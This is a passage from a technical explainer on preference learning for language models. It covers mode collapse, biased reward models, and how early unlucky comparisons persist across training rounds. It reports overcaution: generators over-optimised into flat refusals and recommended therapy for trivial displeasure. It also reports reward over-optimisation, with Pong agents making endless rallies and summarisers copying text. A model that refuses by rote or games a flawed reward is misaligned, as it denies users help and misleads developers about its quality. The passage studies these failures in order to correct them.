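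GX-Chen and colleagues use a different standard, in which every high-reward output should be highly probable, whatever the exact proportions among raters. Mode collapse is the failure to meet this standard, when the generator mostly produces one kind of good output, or mode, and rarely produces the others. The ratio formula shows why this happens even with perfect training. If two outputs have equal rewards, the second factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. A correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another correct answer remains 15 times rarer, whatever the value of β. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which many researchers expected to preserve variety, also leaves that ratio unchanged.

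When a rarer output has the higher reward, β decides which of the two becomes more common. They become equally likely at

β = (r₂ − r₁)/(log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

In one simulation, the formula gave β ≈ 0.132 for this point, and the generator's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. If the reference model in the running example used A for 60% of its answers and D for only 2%, then with the true rewards D would overtake A only below β ≈ 0.12. At β = 0.25, A would still be about six times as common as D. A rare style therefore needs a small β to benefit from a high reward, but a small β also does the most damage if the reward model has misjudged that style.

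The correction of GX-Chen and colleagues is called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It changes the rewards of outputs that score above a chosen threshold. Among these, the method picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, the anchor z, and gives every other output y above the threshold the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The added term cancels the reference model's bias toward z, so the best generator produces all outputs above the threshold equally often. Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards.

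MARA was tested on a language model with 3 billion parameters that had to answer 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the initial model already favoured. With MARA, many runs kept a near-even split. The exact solution for the ordinary objective would have kept the initial ratio between the answers, so it cannot explain why some runs settled on 2, the initially rarer answer. Chance during training is a likely reason, since an answer that happens to appear more often in a few batches gets reinforced more often.

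Results on open-ended questions were less clear. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 with an ordinary algorithm to 4.14 with MARA, a difference of about one standard error. A measure based on similarity of meaning fell slightly. A variant with the KL divergence reversed reached 4.62 distinct kinds. In the running example, MARA with a threshold of 0 would give A and D equal shares under the true rewards. Under the mistaken rewards, only A would pass the threshold, so MARA would not help D.

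*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. It argues that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and that developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability to reinforce rare good outcomes more strongly. With this change and no KL penalty, outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards.

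That rule suits tasks whose rewards have a natural zero, such as those that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no such zero. Adding 2 to every true reward in the running example would give D 39% of the outputs under this rule, and adding 10 would give it 27%.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward can also favour common outputs because raters do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and point to psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

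r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Here α measures how much raters favour text that a language model finds probable. To estimate it, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from a dataset called HelpSteer, in which raters had scored both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness score. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with α estimated at 0.57 using one language model to measure probability and 0.65 using another. The uncertainty was 0.07 in both cases.

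Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and clearer writing may also be more probable. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect real quality. Still, the effect is large and appears with both language models.

Substituting this reward into the reweighting formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

A positive α raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from rare outputs to common ones. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If one of two equally good jokes was twice as probable as the other before training, it would be about 100 times as probable afterwards. The factor of 100 is only illustrative, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

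In the running example, extra comparisons between A and D would gradually correct D's score, but more data would not remove typicality bias. If raters really do prefer familiar text, extra comparisons would only measure that preference more precisely. Typicality bias also cannot explain the loss of D, since the reference model uses all four styles equally often.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by the Tulu-3 models, which have published versions from each stage of training. Their diversity score falls as the poems become more similar in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, compared with 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after training on comparisons. About 70% of the total fall therefore happened before the model learned from any comparisons.

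Verbalized sampling recovered much of the lost variety. In this method, the user asks for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. On the same poem task, this brought diversity after preference training back to around 30%. When asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed mid-song. The generator may therefore still be able to produce kinds of output that no longer appear under ordinary prompts.

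### Telling the causes apart

| Possible cause | Measurement | Result that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the learned reward | Compare the missing kind of output with the dominant kind again, using fresh raters' judgements | The missing kind wins far more often than the reward model predicts |
| A small β or a lopsided reference model | Check the scores against fresh judgements, then apply the reweighting formula | The scores are accurate and the formula predicts the narrow outputs |
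| Chance in generator training | Repeat the training with the same reward model and different random seeds | Different outputs survive in different runs |
| Typicality bias | Match pairs for quality and compare their probabilities under the reference model | Raters prefer the more probable output |
| Earlier training stages | Measure variety after each stage | Most of the fall comes before preference training |

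A small number of new comparisons can reveal a large error in the reward model. In the running example, the reward model predicts that D will win 5 of 20 new comparisons with A, but at its true win rate D would win 12 on average. The developers can get the D-style answers for these comparisons from the reference model, which still produces them a quarter of the time.

Developers could test whether chance in the first batch caused the error by repeating the whole process with several independent first batches. If a different style disappears each time, chance is the likely cause. If the same style always disappears, the raters, the reference model or the design of the batches is more likely to be responsible. Confounded features, for example, would bias the reward model in every repetition. Repeating the full process is expensive, so this test is more practical for small models.

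If the reference model rarely produced D and the reward model also scored it too low, the formula would multiply the two disadvantages. Correcting D's score would make it more common, but A could remain more common than D at moderate values of β.

A diversity score cannot show whether a generator was trained on the mistaken reward or the true one. At β = 0.1, the generator trained on the mistaken reward uses A almost all the time, and the one trained on the true reward uses D almost all the time. Their outputs are about equally narrow, so only a comparison between A and D shows which generator has settled on the wrong style. At β = 1, the generator trained on the mistaken reward still uses all four styles, so its outputs look varied even though its reward model is just as wrong.

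## Why later comparisons can leave an early error in place

After the unlucky first batch, the reward model scores D as low as B and C. A few more comparisons between A and D would probably correct this, since raters prefer D 60% of the time. But raters see only what the generator writes, and the generator has just learned to write fewer D-style answers.

### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, the organisation researchers Denrell and March (2001) called this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then never sits on a cold one either. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, as the commuter did when she gave up the river road after one bad morning. If the road had been unusually clear that day, she would have kept using it and soon learned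 how long it normally takes.

The early theory assumed that learners avoid a disappointing option altogether, whereas a generator with a KL penalty only uses it less. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that using it less is enough to cause the bias. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is 0 and whose standard deviation is 1. The learner draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative, and then averages all the draws. Across many learners, the mean of these final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners have a final average below zero.

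Each payoff counts equally in the final average, so the bias comes entirely from the number of later payoffs. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 after ten more payoffs, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −2/3 after one more. The bias disappears in the long run if sampling continues. Updating by Bayes' rule, which accounts for sample size, removes the bias only on average. When payoffs and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, most learners still underestimate, and a minority balance them by overestimating by larger amounts.

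*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to many rounds and several options. It shows that the observed average of every option is too low in expectation, unless the number of times the learner tries the option doesn't depend on that option's results. The theorem requires that a better record never makes the learner less likely to choose an option, other things being equal, and that when the learner passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others the learner picks.

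The effect appears after three trials. Suppose two options each succeed half the time. Each is tried once, and the third trial goes to whichever did better, or to the first option if they tie. Each option's observed success rate then averages 43.75% instead of 50%.

Methods that favour uncertain options also satisfy the two conditions, so they have the bias too, but it can be much smaller. In a simulation with three options, Nie and colleagues compared a greedy learner, which always chose the option with the highest average so far, with one that gave extra credit to options it had tried less. The bias in the second learner's estimate of the best option quickly went to zero. The greedy learner's bias levelled off instead, because in some runs it settled on a worse option and never collected the results that would have corrected its estimate of the best one.

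### How long A's lead over D lasts

In the running example, A leads D by three wins to one. Suppose the developers leave the generator unchanged and collect new comparisons of its outputs until the two styles are tied.

1. D wins each new A–D comparison with probability 0.6 and A wins with probability 0.4, so A's lead shrinks by 0.2 wins per comparison on average. Removing a lead of two wins takes 2/0.2 = 10 comparisons on average.
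2. The generator writes both answers independently. The chance that one is in style A and the other in style D is 2 × (share of A) × (share of D).
3. Dividing 10 by that chance gives the average number of comparisons of all kinds that raters must make.

| β | Share of A | Share of D | Chance of an A–D pair | Comparisons until A and D are level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 60 |
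| 0.25 | 96.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 440 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.0017% | 0.0034% | 295,000 |

For small β, the last column is close to 5 × 3^(1/β), so it grows exponentially as β falls. At β = 0.05 it would be about 17 billion. Nearly all of the 295,000 comparisons at β = 0.1 are between two A-style answers, so they give no information about D.

The calculation leaves out indirect evidence. D can also gain by beating B or C. At β = 1 such pairs make up another 11% of the total, so the true time is somewhat shorter than 60, but at β = 0.1 they almost never occur. The number of A–D comparisons needed averages ten but varies widely. Four or fewer are enough 53% of the time, but occasional long runs of wins for A raise the average.

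Retraining more often does not reliably help. Suppose the developers refit the reward model and fully retrain the generator after every comparison, still at β = 0.1. The first new A–D pair appears after about 29,500 comparisons. If D wins, the score is 3–2, D's share rises to 1.7%, and the next A–D pair appears after about 30 more comparisons. If A wins, which happens 40% of the time, the score is 4–1, and the next A–D pair takes about 524,000. Frequent retraining speeds up a correction once it has begun, but it also makes the delay after a second unlucky result much longer than the delay after the first.

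These waits are long because both answers are drawn from the same narrowed generator. If the reference model wrote one answer in each pair, a quarter of those answers would be in style D, and A's lead would last about 40 comparisons on average at β = 0.1.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a related result for online direct preference optimisation, in which the generator learns from comparisons of its own outputs without a separate reward model. If the reference model gives the best output too little probability, the trained generator can stay at least 1/8 of a point of value below the best one until the number of rounds is exponential in 1/β. The best output is rare from the start there, while in the running example an unlucky batch makes it rare. In both cases, raters can't correct the error until the generator happens to produce the best output.

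### Overrated outputs

Overrating a route would have done the commuter little harm, since using it would have shown her how long it takes. Comparisons correct overrated outputs less reliably. Suppose that B had won three of its four comparisons with A in the first batch, which happens 4.7% of the time, and the other results had been the same. Raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, so each further A–B comparison would reduce B's two-win lead by half a win on average, and the lead would last an average of four such comparisons. At β = 1, the generator would use B for 64% of its answers and A for 21%, and the lead would last about 15 comparisons of all kinds. At β = 0.1, it would last about 118,000.

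So at β = 1 the overrated style loses its lead four times as fast as the underrated one recovers, partly because B's true disadvantage is larger than D's advantage. At β = 0.1 both errors persist. Raters can correct an overrated style only while the generator still writes answers in other styles, because comparing two B-style answers shows which is better but not whether an A-style answer would beat both.

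This limits where Nie and colleagues' theorem applies. They assume that choosing an option reveals its value, and that better results never make the learner choose it less. A comparison instead tests the difference between two outputs, and a generator produces mixed pairs most often when the two are equally common. With only two styles, A–D pairs would be equally rare whether D outnumbered A 3–1 or A outnumbered D 3–1. Once D led, its further wins would reduce the number of A–D comparisons, which violates the assumption that better results never lead to fewer choices. The scores also could not all be too low, since only the differences between them matter.

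Unusually large early gaps still get less correction than small ones, whichever style is ahead. An exaggerated lead for A removes D, the best style, while the same error in D's favor would not harm a user who wants the best answer.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are poor. Choosing β involves the same trade-off. At β = 1, the generator produces enough D-style answers for raters to correct style D's score fairly soon, but a third of its answers are still in the two worst styles.

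### When each generator becomes the next reference model

Some developers use each round's generator as the reference model for the next round. The KL penalty then limits how far the generator moves in one round, but not how far it moves in total. If the learned reward r stays the same, the best generators in successive rounds are

π₁ ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β) = π_ref × exp(2r/β)

and after n rounds

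πₙ ∝ π_ref × exp(nr/β) = π_ref × exp(r/(β/n))

So n rounds at weight β have the same effect as a single round at β/n with the original reference model. At β = 1, four rounds give the shares in the β = 0.25 row of the table above, and ten rounds give those in the β = 0.1 row. Repeated rounds can therefore remove D almost completely, even if the penalty seems large enough in each round.

New comparisons may correct the reward before that happens, so the outcome depends on how many arrive in the first few rounds. Suppose each round brings 12 new comparisons, as many as the first batch, and the learned reward doesn't change until A and D are level. The first round after training yields two A–D comparisons on average, and the next three yield 1.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Later rounds add so few that the expected total is only 4.6, however many rounds there are. That is enough to bring the styles level about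 half the time. With 100 comparisons a round, the expected total is 39, which would usually be enough, and most of those arrive in the first three rounds.

A moving reference model also makes an early error slow to undo. Suppose the developers discover the true rewards after four rounds, when A is 81 times as common as D in the reference model. With the true rewards and β = 1, each round multiplies D's share relative to A's by only 1.5, so D needs 11 rounds to become more common than A. After ten rounds with the mistaken reward, D would need 28 rounds. If the developers had kept the original reference model, the best generator under the corrected reward would use D more than A after a single round. The periodic version in Asghari and colleagues' experiments avoids building on earlier mistakes by retraining the generator from its initial state after each block of comparisons.

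### When greedy learners fail for ever

Much of the theory of exploration concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes a reward. A greedy learner, which always chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far, can permanently stop choosing the best arm after a single bad result. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and the learner begins by trying each arm once. If the best arm returns 0 and another returns 1, the other arm's average will always stay above 0, so the learner never tries the best arm again.

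That example treats the arms as unrelated. Often a learner knows something about how the rewards are related, so results from one arm give information about others. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when such knowledge keeps a greedy learner from getting stuck on an inferior arm, for any finite set of possible reward functions. The answer depends on whether the true reward function has a decoy, which is another possible reward function that ranks an inferior arm first and gives that arm its true reward.

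The running example fits this definition if each style is an arm. The true rewards are 0 for A and 0.41 for D. The mistaken reward function also assigns 0 to A, but it assigns −1.10 to D. A learner that keeps choosing A gets no evidence against the mistaken function, however precisely it measures A's reward.

Slivkins and colleagues call a problem with no decoy self-identifiable, because learning the true reward of any inferior arm is enough to show that it is inferior. Suppose a learner is given the fact that the average rewards of two arms add up to 1. If it keeps choosing one arm and measures an average of 0.4, it calculates an average of 0.6 for the other arm and switches.

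The theorem covers both cases. In a self-identifiable problem, a greedy learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever data it begins with. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample of each arm, then with positive probability it chooses the decoy's arm in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

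The proof that a greedy learner can fail permanently combines two chance events. The initial samples of the other arms match the decoy, and the average for the decoy's arm then stays near its true value for ever. The events are independent and each has a positive probability, so both can happen together. But the guaranteed probability of failure can be extremely small, because it falls exponentially with the number of arms and rises only when the possible reward functions are easy to tell apart. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often a greedy learner fails permanently.

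Decoys are common both when rewards are linear in known features and when the learner knows only that similar arms have similar values. Greedy learning fails on almost all problems of either kind. The results are more mixed when the learner receives a context before each choice, as a generator receives a prompt. Greedy learning can then succeed if rewards are linear and the contexts vary enough.

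The greedy learner in the theorem always picks one arm, but a generator in preference learning samples at random. With a fixed reference model and bounded scores, D's share cannot fall below a certain level, so A–D comparisons keep arriving and eventually correct the score. This correction takes 295,000 comparisons, so a developer with a limited budget may never reach it. With a moving reference model, D's share has no such lower limit. The expected total number of A–D comparisons can then be finite, so there is some chance that D never recovers.

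The feedback also differs. Slivkins and colleagues consider only problems in which the learner observes its reward, but raters' comparisons don't reveal one, which makes greedy learning harder. If an answer's reward depends only on its style, each answer in an A–A pair wins half the time under every possible reward function, so the result can't rule any of them out. A greedy learner could then get stuck on the first arm even in the example where the two arms' rewards add up to 1, because it would never find out that the first arm's reward is 0.4.

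Real answers in the same style also vary, which can help correct an early error. Suppose D-style answers usually contain a worked example and a few A-style answers do too. If raters prefer those A-style answers, the reward model may learn to score worked examples higher, which would raise D's score even if no comparison had included a D-style answer. Whether this happens depends on which features the styles share and how the network represents them, so developers can't count on it.

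### Raising an output that the generator rarely writes

Suppose the developers find the error, collect fresh A–D comparisons with help from the reference model, and correct D's score. If they restart training from the reference model, D begins with 25% of the outputs and can recover normally. If they continue from the narrowed generator, recovery is harder because reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that the generator has sampled and the reward model has scored highly, and this generator rarely samples D-style answers. At β = 0.1, it would initially produce about 34 of them in every 2 million answers, which is the number of answers that the generators of Ziegler and colleagues wrote during training.

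A simplified generator shows how slow this is. Give it one adjustable number θ for each style and turn those numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to exp(θ). Training on the average reward then changes D's number at the rate

dθ_D/dt = π(D) × (r(D) − average reward)

The push on D equals its advantage over the average times its current share, so a style that almost never appears gets almost no push, however high its score. With only A and D, true rewards and no KL penalty, D becomes as common as A after 6 units of training time if A starts out 3 times as common. It takes 111 units if A starts out 81 times as common, and about 73,000 if A starts out 59,049 times as common.

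A KL penalty toward the original reference model helps somewhat, because it favours outputs that have become rarer than they were under that model. At β = 0.1, it raises D's initial advantage over A from 0.41 to 1.50. But the update still multiplies this larger advantage by D's tiny share of the generator's samples.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the problem using reward variance, the variance of the learned scores over the generator's own outputs. When nearly all of the generator's answers get the same score, this variance is close to zero, and so is the gradient that training follows. Their first theorem shows that the time needed to raise the average learned or true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance.

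In the running example with corrected scores, the reward variance is 0.44 for the reference model's outputs and 0.00004 for outputs from the generator trained at β = 0.1. If nothing else in the bound changed, the minimum time would be about 22 times as long. The real delay can be much longer, as the calculation with two styles shows. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a suitably chosen reward model can raise the true reward in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of some sufficiently good output. This upper limit is much longer when p is 1 in 59,000 than when it is 1 in 4.

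A reward model can therefore rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a generator very slowly. It can also train one generator well and another badly, if the second almost never produces the outputs that the reward model scores highly. Razin and colleagues prove this for different initial generators, but it also applies to a single generator before and after its range of outputs narrows.

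The researchers tested how much reward variance matters on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model in place of human raters. They trained five reward models on comparisons between the initial generator's outputs and comparisons between outputs from an existing dataset, mixed in different proportions. They designed a sixth to rank all outputs perfectly but give them similar scores. After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial generator's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were very few reward models and the sixth was deliberately both accurate and low in variance. With longer training, the language model stopped improving sooner when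 it was trained with less accurate reward models, and its true reward sometimes fell.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise their variance, but it would also amplify the noise in the training updates. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that this rescaling didn't change the pattern.

Recovery can take even longer when the generator starts out producing mostly bad outputs. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three outputs, where the generator initially produces the worst one 94% of the time. If the best output starts at 5% and the middle one at 1%, the generator is close to the best solution after 100 updates. With those two shares swapped, training first moves toward the middle output and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

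Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this mechanism self-trapping. When a generator nearly always writes A and occasionally writes B, training lowers B's probability, and most of what B loses goes to A. This can initially lower D's probability even though D has the highest reward. Their remedy weights each update by the output's advantage multiplied by its surprisal, which is larger for improbable outputs. For bandit problems, they prove that a limiting version of the method escapes the trap in time that grows with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio (about 11 for a ratio of 59,049). They also tested the method on a small image-recognition problem, where it recovered from bad starting points faster than the standard method. The method relies on a correct reward, so it would not have helped D before the developers corrected D's score.

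It is unclear how often language models get stuck this badly. Razin and colleagues point out that they rarely become almost deterministic, and their proofs about accuracy and recovery assume exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for every output. But a generator can vary its wording widely and still write in only one style. Its reward variance may then seem adequate because some A-style answers score higher than others. Training would quickly favor those answers while D stayed as rare as before.

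## Experiments with feedback collected once and in repeated rounds

In the running example, one unlucky batch changes what raters see from then on. To demonstrate this early bias in a trained system, researchers would have to change only the first comparisons and record which kinds of output the generator still writes several rounds later. The best-known experiments mostly test other problems. Several show over-optimisation, which can happen even after thousands of accurate comparisons. Others show a reward model losing accuracy because the generator's outputs no longer resemble the ones raters compared. This shift can lead to over-optimisation even if the generator hasn't dropped any good kind of output.

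### All the comparisons at the start

In an early test, Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected all of them at the beginning, before the game-playing agent (the generator in this setting) had learned anything. Agents trained this way performed poorly. In Pong, where a player scores by hitting the ball past the opponent, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

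The researchers attribute this to the agent reaching different situations as it improves, so the early comparisons had taught the reward model only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins very few, which is probably why the model learned to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them.

Rater error and a shortage of comparisons can't explain the result. A program made about 5,000 comparisons and always preferred the clip with the higher game score. When comparisons were spread over training, 3,300 were enough for Pong agents to match or nearly match agents trained on the real score. So the experiment shows the effect of a shift in behaviour, not of a small, unlucky batch. It resembles early bias in one respect, since the comparisons probably contained very few winning shots. If comparisons had resumed after the agent settled into endless rallies,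 they would still have contained few winning shots.

Christiano and colleagues had noticed that the standard reinforcement learning algorithm could explore too little when the reward kept changing. So in the robot tasks they adjusted its bonus for varied actions, the only setting they changed.

### Online and offline summaries

Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online collection of human judgements of text. The two versions did equally well at continuing a passage in a given style. With 5,000 judgements each, raters split 50–50 between them on positive sentiment and 52–48 in favour of the online version on vivid description. Offline generators trained on 20,000 judgements were hardly better than those trained on 5,000. The researchers suggest that the collection method mattered little because these tasks need so few judgements.

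Summaries were different. The table gives the percentage of articles for which raters preferred the summary by the first generator named.

| Generators compared | Forum posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 judgements online against 60,000 offline | 64% | 65% |
| 60,000 online against 30,000 online | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 online against 15,000 online | 79% | 47% |

The online version won on both datasets, and the offline generator's summaries of forum posts were often inaccurate. The paper's introduction gives the online version's share on forum posts as 71%. But the other rows show how much chance affects a single training run. On forum posts, a generator trained on 60,000 judgements lost 60–40 to one trained on half as many, which is nearly as large a gap as that between online and offline. On news articles, online collection also scored 3 points higher on an automatic measure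 of overlap with human-written summaries, but the researchers warn that this gap may be largely noise.

Online collection didn't stop the outputs from narrowing. The generator trained on 60,000 online judgements copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for forum posts and 98% of the time for news. The share of news summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10% before training to 78% afterwards. Raters preferred the trained generator's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of forum posts and 84% of news articles.

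One explanation from Ziegler and colleagues is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The initial model sometimes copied, and training reinforced the copied summaries because they were accurate. They also suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. In either case, the reward model had learned what raters chose, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have confirmed it. An answer like D, by contrast, would win most of its comparisons if raters saw it.

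One feature of the online version could help correct an early error. Raters received sets of four outputs at a constant rate, with two outputs in each set from the initial model and two from the current generator. The researchers used these sets to track progress and could also add them to the reward model's training data. In the running example, 44% of these sets would include a D-style answer even if the current generator no longer wrote any.

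Ziegler and colleagues still advised against fully online collection. A bug in any one of the data collection, the reward model or the generator training stopped all three, and the system might train on a careless rater's answers before anyone identified the problem. They recommended periodic collection instead, in which developers hold the reward model fixed while training the generator.

### Weekly rounds with human raters

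Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in rounds of about a week. After each round, they added the new comparisons to the earlier ones and trained new reward models and generators instead of continuing to train the old ones. Raters clearly preferred the resulting generator to one trained without the later rounds, but it was also trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings.

To remove these advantages, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter generators on equal amounts of data with identical settings. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 from generators trained in later rounds, and 15,000 from an intermediate method in which an early reward model picked the best of several answers. Raters clearly preferred the generator trained on the mixture.

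Newer outputs therefore made the comparisons more useful, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the later rounds from that of the intermediate method. It also doesn't show whether the later comparisons brought back kinds of answers that early training had removed. The researchers wanted to correct the reward model's poor accuracy at high scores, where it had little data, so they were mainly addressing a shift in the outputs.

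They worried that narrower outputs would limit the variety of the next comparisons. To partly counter this, they let raters talk to several versions at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds. In the running example at β = 0.1, suppose half of the versions in use still behaved like the initial generator. A's lead over D would then last about 160 comparisons if both answers in a pair came from the same version, and about 64 if each answer came from a version picked at random. It would last 295,000 comparisons if only the newest version were used.

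A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, could also reveal some errors caused by chance. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a generator on the scores from one model and checked its outputs with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the generator had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher average scores, a sign of over-optimisation. In the running example, two independent first batches would both put A clearly ahead of D only 3% of the time, so a second reward model would usually give reason to doubt the first. This check wouldn't reveal a mistake that both halves share, as Bai and colleagues point out.

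Many generators made such a shared mistake at an earlier stage of the project, giving the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. For harmful requests, raters had been choosing the *more* harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply, so that the researchers could explore how the models fail. As a result, the comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains why the request is harmful. A flat refusal already scored very well, and the generators over-optimised for it.

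The therapy example resembles early bias more than the Pong agent does, because a valuable kind of answer was scarce in the data and the generator learned to give a poor substitute. But the cause was the instruction to raters, so a larger batch collected under the same instruction would have had the same gap. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and they planned to ask raters for the best reply in future.

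Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a typical commercial data contract as lasting about six weeks. In his account, the first deliveries serve partly to refine the instructions, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Discarding them removes their direct effect on the reward model. But if a generator trained on those batches wrote the answers for the following weeks, the early batches still influence which outputs raters compare. Lambert also says the need for comparisons of a model's own outputs is not well documented. Much of the evidence is indirect, such as reports from developers who found several stages of training useful.

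### Four rounds with a simulated rater

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most detailed study of what to carry over between rounds. The generator had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the raters. Smaller reward models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, learned from the larger one's choices.

In each round, the researchers collected one comparison for each of 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model and trained the generator for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, they tested the generator on 2,000 new instructions and compared the learned reward with the true reward, which was the score from the 7-billion-parameter model.

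The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001. A tenfold increase in an output's probability therefore reduced the reward by 0.00023 points, far too little to restrain the generator. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought that even this might be unnecessary. In both cases the length of training did more than the penalty to limit how far the generator moved, so the reweighting formula describes a distribution that training was moving toward but had not reached when it stopped.

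In the first round, the generator over-optimised so badly that its average true reward fell below zero once its KL divergence from the initial model passed about 200. When the researchers kept all comparisons and restarted the generator each round, the gap between learned and true reward narrowed from round to round, and the generator reached a higher true reward at the same divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

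They also compared the full distributions of learned and true rewards, since an average can hide errors among the highest scores, which affect training most. They rescaled both sets of rewards to the same mean and spread, then measured the distance between the distributions. This distance fell at first, then grew when the generator moved far from the initial model, and it grew fastest in the first round. New comparisons had made the reward model accurate for a wider range of outputs, but training could still take the generator beyond that range.

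### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues tried training the reward model on all comparisons collected so far, on the newest round only, and on 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from all rounds so far. In each case they restarted the generator from the initial model.

Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this meant training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The equal sample, which mixed in older comparisons without increasing the total, did only slightly better than the newest round alone, so most of the advantage of keeping everything probably came from the amount of data.

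Earlier systems had made different choices about which comparisons to use. Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model to all their data. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would have enough influence when the agent's behaviour changed.

In the running example, suppose β = 0.1 and the developers restart the generator from the reference model every round. After the unlucky first batch, the generator writes almost only A-style answers, and a second batch of 12 comparisons has a 99.9% chance of containing nothing else.

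If the developers keep both batches, the new one adds no evidence about the other styles, so D's score does not change and the generator keeps using A.

If the developers keep only the second batch and fit a new reward model that starts from equal scores, the scores of the four styles stay equal. The generator goes back to using each style 25% of the time, so the third batch contains all four. D can be compared again, but B and C also return, even though the first batch had correctly marked them as worse. Discarding old comparisons thus removes the mistake about D along with everything else the developers had learned. A real reward model has no separate score for each style, and its scores for styles missing from the newest batch would depend on how it generalised from A-style answers.

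The developers could avoid this choice by adding comparisons between the reference model's answers and the current generator's. They could then keep what they know about B and C while collecting new evidence about D.

### Combining old and new reward models

Training on all the comparisons takes longer each round, so Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry over information by combining the reward models from every round. They averaged the models' scores for each output, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' weights to make a single model.

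With reward models of 70 million parameters, these methods did about as well as using the newest reward model alone, and worse than keeping all the comparisons. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they did nearly as well as keeping all the comparisons.

These methods treat underrated outputs differently. Suppose the first reward model scores D 1.10 below A, and a later one, fitted after raters have seen D again, correctly scores it 0.41 above A. The average of the two still puts D 0.35 below A, so at β = 0.1 the generator would produce about 30 A-style answers for every D-style one. Taking the lowest score would leave D 1.10 below A for as long as the first reward model remains in the set, no matter how many later models score D above A.

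Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism. It suits Wolf and colleagues' aim of reducing over-optimisation, but it is a poor remedy for early bias against a good style.

### Restarting or continuing the generator

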